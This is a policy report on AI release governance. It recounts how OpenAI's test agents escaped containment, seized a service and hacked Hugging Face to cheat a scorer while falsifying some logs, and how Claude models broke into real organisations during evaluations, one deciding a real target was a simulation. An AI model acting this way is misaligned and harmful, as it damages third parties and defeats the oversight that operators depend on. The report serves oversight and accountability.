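| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software service | They took the service offline, made fixes and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
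| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | Staff investigated but saw no link to Hugging Face yet |
| 20 July | Login details the agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and shut down the test |

OpenAI told the public about the attack on 21 July, about a week after it ended. Agents got out again on 8 July, the day after the tests restarted, and broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took four private collections of code and read a limited amount of internal data. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

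OpenAI might eventually have found the break-in without Hugging Face's announcement, because its own monitoring produced the alert on 19 July. But staff confirmed the connection by comparing information with Hugging Face, the victim. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, an OpenAI engineer said at a security conference in August that staff had not realised the models had escaped a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

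Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the best outside account of the attack on Hugging Face. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could cheat it.

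AI models have tried to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries, all on a small scale. A company that relies on such records to judge its models can't assume the records are complete.

The agents achieved things together that the investigators thought none could have managed alone, so a test that scores agents one at a time could badly underestimate them. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, as High rather than Critical. Yet OpenAI concluded in its own report that agents working together had successfully attacked well-protected systems, which sounds close to its definition of Critical. The agents had not been told to attack Hugging Face. The rating may differ from what happened because it describes a single model, while hundreds of agents carried out the attack and shared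 what they found.

The investigators were unpaid and spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove confidential details from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their remit also excluded how staff responded to the breach. The record of missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent embarrassing details about itself but may have left some out.

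Getting information to leaders seems to have been a bigger problem than detection. Responders knew about the message board by 27 June. According to OpenAI's report, more than a week later the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know that it existed or understand why it mattered. Boeing had a similar problem when its programme leaders approved a more powerful MCAS without knowing about the 10-second test. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI is now centralising its incident response, which should help, because fixing a software service after an outage does little about agents that have learned to look for a way out.

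Training may have taught the models to use forbidden methods. Axios reports that some received rewards during training after using such methods to finish a task. OpenAI could have found this by looking closely at what it was rewarding, long before anyone proposed a launch.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic later found a fourth.

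In all three incidents, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a mistake in the setup, which Anthropic shared with its testing contractor Irregular, had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

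The models reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on, and the research model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Mythos 5 first reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if this was the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse, whereas testers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better. Anthropic suggests that its newer models may respond more appropriately, but admits that three isolated cases can't establish this.

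Occasional spot checks would almost certainly have missed these incidents. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one of them, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. But when Anthropic began a targeted search on 23 July, it stopped its cyber tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. Nobody had looked for the evidence earlier, although some of it had been in the company's records for about three months.

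Anthropic could not have counted on the victims to raise the alarm either. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. OpenAI connected its models to the July attack after Hugging Face went public. OpenAI then went public too, which led Anthropic to start its own search. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, both companies might have taken much longer to discover their models' involvement.

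The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta also traced its incident to Irregular. Two competing companies therefore had the same blind spot because they used the same contractor. Irregular says it has resolved the problem.

### Which dangers a release gate could have caught

OpenAI foresaw that a model might become dangerously good at cyberattacks. It first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models came near that level, and it recognised the ability in Astra before releasing the model, as a release gate is meant to ensure. But OpenAI also predicted in 2025 that a model might escape its containment, and it still restarted its tests on 7 July 2026, two days after it found that agents had taken over one of its services.

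By then, OpenAI had enough evidence to foresee another escape. The company partly accepts this, writing that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." Its records also contained a hint about the target, because agents in training had used exposed Hugging Face login details in May. OpenAI found no connection between that episode and the July attack, and doesn't say in its report that anyone noticed the May episode at the time.

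Outsiders could have predicted the general danger, if not the details. Security experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that basic precautions, such as closer monitoring and test systems with no outside network connection, might have prevented the escapes or given earlier warning. METR had also recorded dozens of incidents of AI agents misbehaving across all the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

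Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts its staff investigate in an ordinary month, and if there are hundreds, letting one test continue on 27 June was an understandable mistake. The decision to restart after 5 July is harder to excuse, because staff knew by then that agents had gained administrator control. The scale of what followed was probably the hardest part to foresee. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without permission.

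Even a perfect pre-release check would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model. The company says its production safeguards would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but it had turned them off to measure what the models could do. It now requires a model like Astra to pass an alignment test before staff can use it. This check happens earlier, but someone still has to run the first test without knowing what the model can do. The safest way to do that is probably to start with a few agents on a disconnected machine and allow more only as results come in.

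In July, before the breach became public, a United Nations panel of 40 experts warned that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, the journalist Olivia Le Poidevin reported. The panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published a brief on the breach itself on 21 September. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), the panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

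The panel's conclusion is cautious, since it doesn't predict that people will lose control, and OpenAI's findings about Astra support it. Investigators could reconstruct the July attack largely because the agents had left thousands of messages and written out their reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it.

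## Who inside a company can stop a release, and what its written rules bind

Recognising a dangerous model achieves little unless someone can block its release, even if the chief executive objects. At most leading AI companies, the chief executive or a small group of executives makes the final decision on releases. OpenAI and Anthropic have created bodies that could restrain their executives, but there is no public record of either body blocking a release.

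### Who has the final word

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's leaders can decide on a release without the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that reviews test results. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the leaders' decision.

That committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed on several conditions not to go to court to block the change. The committee now belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. On safety questions,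 the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

As written, this is the strongest internal authority to stop a release at any of the leading companies. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The other three members sat on both. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for a delay until OpenAI had added protections, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so.

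Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, took over as its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. The officer and the chief executive decide on releases together. Stelling and colleagues found no detailed description of a similar post at any of the other 11 companies they studied. But they couldn't tell whether the officer is meant to make decisions or challenge them, and an officer who does both has to check his own judgement.

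The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, but the Trust was late to use its power to choose directors. TIME reported in 2024 that the Trust would appoint three of five directors by that November, but in May 2025 Anthropic still listed only four directors in total. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without its members' consent.

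Going public may have made Anthropic's directors slightly more accountable for safety. Shareholders in a public benefit corporation can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose. Delaware law normally requires them to own 2% of the shares, or about $34 billion worth at Anthropic's late-November value. Once a company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough. These suits are hard to win because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have made that decision. The same rule helps protect directors who give up profit for safety.

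Outsiders know much less about who could stop a release at Google DeepMind. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a legal structure that would limit Google's control over powerful AI, but that Google ended the talks in 2021. An earlier version of the company's safety framework named three councils that reviewed its decisions. In the September 2025 version, DeepMind replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".

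Meta and xAI each depend heavily on one person. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of Meta's votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him. Elon Musk controls xAI, which gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024 and became part of SpaceX in 2026. A founder with this much control could hold back a model without fearing shareholders, but nobody inside the company can make him do it.

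The percentages below are the grades Stelling and colleagues gave each company's written rules on risk governance. Anthropic's grade is for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Who inside could overrule them | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leaders | Safety and Security Committee | 35% |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, with some directors chosen by the Trust | 49% |
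| Google DeepMind | An unnamed governance body | Google and its parent company, Alphabet | 12% |
| Meta | A leadership team | A board that Zuckerberg can replace | 15% |
| xAI | Not clearly stated | Nobody against Musk's wishes | 16% |

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had clear legal authority to do it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no vote.

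Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept. Many of them expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's departure put that sale in doubt. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, signed the letter too. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

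People still disagree about why the board acted. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said Altman had withheld information for years, including his ownership of OpenAI's start-up investment fund. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and setting executives against each other.

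WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for part of those five days, also said that the board hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Reuters reported that researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a powerful discovery, but a source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter.

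These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If directors rely on the chief executive to tell them whether a safety review took place and they can't trust him, they have a safety problem even if they don't object to any particular model.

The directors suddenly removed a popular leader and barely explained why. That was much more drastic than stopping a release, so the episode doesn't prove that a board can't stop one. Employees might accept a month's delay to one model, especially if the board published its reasons. The Safety and Security Committee can now order such a delay without dismissing anyone. But if it kept blocking important launches, it would face much the same pressure from employees who own shares and from investors whose money the company needs.

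### Directors' duty to watch for danger

Directors who ignore a company's main safety risk can also face a lawsuit. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up some system for monitoring central risks. They must also respond to serious warnings that reach them.

*Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 Delaware Supreme Court case, involved the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. Managers had seen positive tests for listeria in the factories, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream and allowed the shareholders' case to continue.

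In 2021 a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Shareholders alleged that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety, and that the directors had treated the Lion Air crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge allowed the case to proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience and appoint an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns.

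Insurers paid the settlement to Boeing. In this kind of suit, shareholders claim on the company's behalf for a loss it has suffered, so these suits nearly always come after the harm. If a dangerous product hasn't yet hurt anyone, the company has no loss to claim for, and shareholders have little reason to examine the board's minutes.

A court will also rarely hold directors liable under this duty if they set up a committee, listened to its reports and made an honest mistake. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee probably meets the first requirement. The duty to respond to warnings may matter more after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said in July 2026 that it would take its review of the breach to the committee. If a worse incident followed and the minutes showed that directors had done nothing, they would be in a similar position to Boeing's board after the Lion Air crash. In 2023 a Delaware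 court extended the duty to executives, so a safety officer who ignored such a warning could also be liable.

### Employees who object

OpenAI has given some employees the power to stop a model during research. Under rules announced in August 2026, its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. Staff let a test continue after the security alert in June, but the new rules require the people who want to continue to show that it is safe.

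The rule doesn't cover launches, so an employee who objects to one has to persuade executives or speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox reported this, the company apologised and released former employees from the promise. Two months later, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms.

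In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter about a gap in whistleblower law. Ordinary protections cover people who report a crime or a broken regulation, but releasing a dangerous model might break no law. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer in another department who discovers such a danger may have to rely on older, weaker laws.

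The companies' promises to whistleblowers vary widely. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90% for allowing anonymous reports, protecting the people who make them, and giving up contracts that prevent criticism. They gave OpenAI 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate.

At Anthropic, at least, some senior people speak freely. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that tests whether the company's models are as well behaved as they seem, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he also said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He kept his job, which is encouraging, but his warning didn't require anyone to stop anything.

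Companies can also weaken internal criticism by reorganising the people who provide it. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, the previous month. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). ITPro reports that when California sued OpenAI, Bonta complained more broadly about an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. His office had negotiated the 2025 conditions, so he evidently doesn't think a committee with the power to halt releases is enough.

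### Grades for the safety frameworks

The grades in the table above come from a study by SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. Stelling and her co-authors compared the frameworks of 12 companies with the methods used in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. They wrote 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) and marked down vague promises, so a company that said it "may" do something scored lower than one that said it "will".

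Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and OpenAI was second, at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice in every category from its competitors would have scored only 54%.

The worst gaps were basic. No company stated how likely a catastrophe would have to be before it considered the risk unacceptable. OpenAI quantifies severe harm, but its framework doesn't make clear whether it would accept a 1% chance of such harm or only one in a million. Most companies also had no process for finding kinds of risk they hadn't already listed. The companies did better at describing how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%.

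The grades measure what companies have written, and a company can behave much better or worse than its documents suggest. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they checked whether a company promised a process, not whether the process was any good. The rankings also depend on the criteria chosen. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than the frameworks, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in the Stelling ranking.

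A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company is dangerous, but good evidence that outsiders can hold it to few commitments. If a company has never said what risk it will accept, nobody can show that it has accepted more than it said it would.

### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the companies agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. They also agreed to publish their frameworks in time for a summit in Paris in February 2025.

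Four more companies joined the original 16. By December 2025, only 12 of the 20 (60%) had published a framework, which was the easiest promise to check. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that hadn't, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed.

Commitments to stop development are weaker. METR found conditions for halting in only eight of the 12 frameworks, and no company scored above 50% on the clarity of these commitments. Meta, for example, would stop if it couldn't reduce a critical risk, but it counts a risk as critical only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. That condition might not be met if a competitor had already released a similar model. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system.

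xAI published a draft in time for Paris and promised a final version within three months, but took six. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. In between, it released Grok 4, whose results in cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's threshold, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI may have had a good reason to drop the thresholds, but it didn't publish one.

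OpenAI also changed its main rule in April 2025. At the time of the summit, it said it would not release a model that still scored above "Medium" risk with safeguards in place. It now asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The two rules could lead to the same decision, but outsiders could compare a published score with the old limit, while the new rule depends on what OpenAI's leaders consider sufficient.

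### Rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for doing so. OpenAI must confirm that the danger in the world has really changed, and admit publicly that it is adjusting its rules. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than the competitor's.

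The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards protect nobody if an attacker can simply use another company's model. This is less convincing when every model's safeguards block some attempts. Suppose a competitor's model blocks half of all attempts at misuse and OpenAI's blocks 99%. If an attacker tries each model once and the results are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 50.5%. If OpenAI's model blocked only 60%, it would still be safer than its competitor's, but the attacker's chance would rise to 70%, and OpenAI would fail its own condition about overall risk. The clause is therefore stricter than critics might assume, provided that OpenAI does this calculation honestly.

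A provision like this becomes more dangerous when several companies have one. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in September 2025, and Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor's model had already created most of the risk. Each company could then cite the others to justify weakening its own rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, replies that fixed rules could put careful companies at a disadvantage without reducing the overall danger. Both concerns are reasonable, and companies can't resolve them by separately rewriting their own policies.

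### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it expects to delay development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe serious.

Anthropic's main reason was that a company that pauses alone may leave the least careful developers to set the pace. Kaplan told TIME that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had found that any company acting alone probably couldn't provide some of the protections planned for future models, especially those against spying by governments. When it wrote the first policy, it had hoped governments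 would follow with rules for everyone, but they mostly hadn't.

These are serious arguments, and a policy a company intends to follow may be worth more than a stricter one it would abandon under pressure. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained its change at length, while xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some of their commitments without clear justification. But the timing supports critics who expected companies to keep voluntary promises only until they became burdensome. The pledge barely constrained Anthropic in 2023, when its models were far from the company's most serious thresholds.

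Nine months after removing the promise, Anthropic delayed its next training run anyway. AI companies have only short leads over one another, so the delay may well have been more than its policy required. A company can evidently be cautious without a binding rule, but if it changes its mind, its employees and the public have no rule to cite.

### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that if a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three areas the company tracks, it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But the framework didn't contain such a standard, because no model was close to needing one.

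OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra, but it didn't stop all work on the model. Eleven days later, some training and testing of Astra was continuing under new security rules, while many other jobs were still on hold until they met those rules. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, said that people couldn't proceed with their work until they met the requirements, however long that took.

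Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on the interpretation. On a strict reading, development should have stopped completely. OpenAI could answer that it hadn't yet confirmed the Critical rating, or that the new security rules were the missing standard. If the second answer is right, OpenAI can end a halt by writing the standard itself, and nobody else has to agree that it is high enough. The rule is useful because it makes the company stop and think, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection.

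The same month, OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was also holding back its largest planned training run. On 28 September it was still working on a document to codify its new practices. OpenAI wrote then that it wants safety documentation for each training run. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI called this an aspiration.

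OpenAI's practice had therefore become stricter than its written rules, and the company had built some of that practice into software. In its research systems, a model must get permission from Control Room, the company's emergency stop, before it produces any output, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification, and a second model that monitors the first can trigger a stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request until it is working again. This check is harder to overlook than a written policy, but someone at OpenAI still decides which justifications to approve.

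Legal duties have made it harder to tell which rules bind a company. OpenAI (2026) published a separate compliance framework in May and described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation, with some practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, which Stelling and colleagues judged in 2025 to be less comprehensive than its main policy. A company that leaves its most ambitious promises out of its legal compliance document may be harder to penalise for breaking them.

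### A test for promises about stopping

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a simple test of a company's claim that someone can stop a dangerous model. They ask for the name of the person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, and a number that someone else can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. They also ask for evidence that someone has used the power to stop a model or tested it in front of independent observers, though a company that has done neither can meet this requirement by saying so.

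OpenAI and Anthropic do fairly well on two of the four parts:

| Requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | "Leadership", as a group | Two job titles, each held by one person |
| A date | Framework from April 2025, committee's powers from October 2025 | Policy from February 2026 |
| A number | A pause after 30 minutes of doubt and a stop within 35 seconds, but no count of challenged releases | A 14-day wait before internal use of new models, but no count of challenged releases |
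| A stop, used or tested | An 11-day training halt and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Claude Mythos Preview held back for four months and a delayed training run |

Anthropic does better on the first requirement because its chief executive is publicly known, although Rosenbacke and colleagues want a person's name, not a title. Both companies give figures for how long a stop takes or lasts. Neither company commits in its framework to reporting how often people object to a release or how often an objection changes the decision. These figures would be more informative than the number of cancelled launches, because a good objection can lead a company to fix a model long before it would have to cancel the launch.

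Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies write a record before each important decision, showing who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse it. The public would see a summary with the decision-maker's name, but the names of people who objected would stay private. If someone overrode a warning and the model later caused harm, the company couldn't blame a committee. The record would cover decisions made well before a launch, such as treating an incident as minor, one of OpenAI's mistakes before the Hugging Face breach.

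The paper acknowledges that naming people can distort their decisions. Surgeons whose death rates are published may avoid the sickest patients, and an executive who fears blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend. The paper therefore proposes judging a decision by whether it was reasonable on the evidence available, not by how it turned out. Three of its authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting the idea.

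The test also has a gap, because a company can pass the last part with a stop that its own chief executive ordered. All four stops in the table appear to have been management decisions. They show that executives sometimes hold back a model they believe is dangerous, but not what would happen if the executives thought a model was safe and a director or safety officer disagreed. OpenAI's committee could provide some evidence of this without revealing secrets by publishing how many releases it has examined and how many it has delayed, even if it has delayed none.

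## What outside evaluators and laws add

If a company's executives wrongly believe that a dangerous model is safe, an outsider could help by examining the evidence they misread, telling the public about it, or stopping the release. An outsider may have one of these powers without the others. In 2026, METR saw more of Anthropic's internal data than ever before, but it couldn't have stopped a launch.

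### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The speedup matters for release decisions because faster progress leaves less time to examine each model before the next one arrives.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mainly for analysing data. METR's list of what it received, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training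 compute, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic refused a few requests, and the interviews left out some especially sensitive subjects. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

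The main public evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up comes from its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other assumptions about how task difficulty varies, METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included other developers' models, it got 1.4. A figure of 1.1 would mean Anthropic had barely sped up, so the case for a doubling depends partly on evidence that METR saw but the public can't see. METR's staff disagreed about some of that evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

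METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though Anthropic's staff couldn't agree on a share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very weak evidence, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Still, it could be consistent with a doubling for the whole company. Suppose AI makes a fraction $f$ of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. The overall speed-up is then

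$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/12}$$

The overall speed-up is 2 when $f$, the share of the work AI does, is about 55%. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the speed-up would be only 2.2, because people would still have to do the other 45%, such as waiting for a training run or deciding what to try next. How much faster Anthropic can go therefore depends on whether AI can take over the remaining work. METR saw no convincing evidence of anything that would block progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and isn't confident.

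The estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. It could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

METR's access to Anthropic's internal models clearly mattered. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could have seen a jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. But Anthropic had already noticed the acceleration. Its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, which METR raised by including newer internal models. METR's main contribution was to check what the company had told the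 public.

### The threshold in Anthropic's August report

On 14 August, Anthropic published a Risk Report covering its models up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". On this basis, it judged that its models hadn't reached an early warning threshold for automated research.

The private version, which METR was allowed to read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration might plausibly have exceeded two. From figures in the same document, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. This is 1.5% below two, a much smaller gap than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more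 informative. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both judgements can be right, because a threshold that serves as an early warning has to be crossed before the danger arrives. By November, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to a comment quoted by Mowshowitz.

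The answer also depends on whether the threshold counts the whole acceleration or only the part caused by AI. METR's October estimate of two would put Anthropic right on the threshold under the first reading. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the figure under the second reading is about 1.8, which is below the threshold. A company that wants to keep going can choose the second reading without saying anything false.

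Anthropic was more cautious about biology. In the same August report, it decided to act as though its models could significantly help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, according to the investment platform Webull. It could have treated the research threshold the same way. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best tests had become too easy for the models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August report, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would like companies to honour thresholds even then.

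METR had raised similar concerns in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was poor evidence of the overall risk because of its size, wording and framing.

METR's review of the August report came out 83 days after the report and 113 days after 15 July. METR may have shared its view with Anthropic much earlier, but the public didn't learn that the company might have passed a warning sign until it had finished training two more models, Model 3 and Model 4. Publishing the review also didn't cause Anthropic's later training delay, since the company had already disclosed a delay in its October prospectus.

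### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what had been removed. It acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

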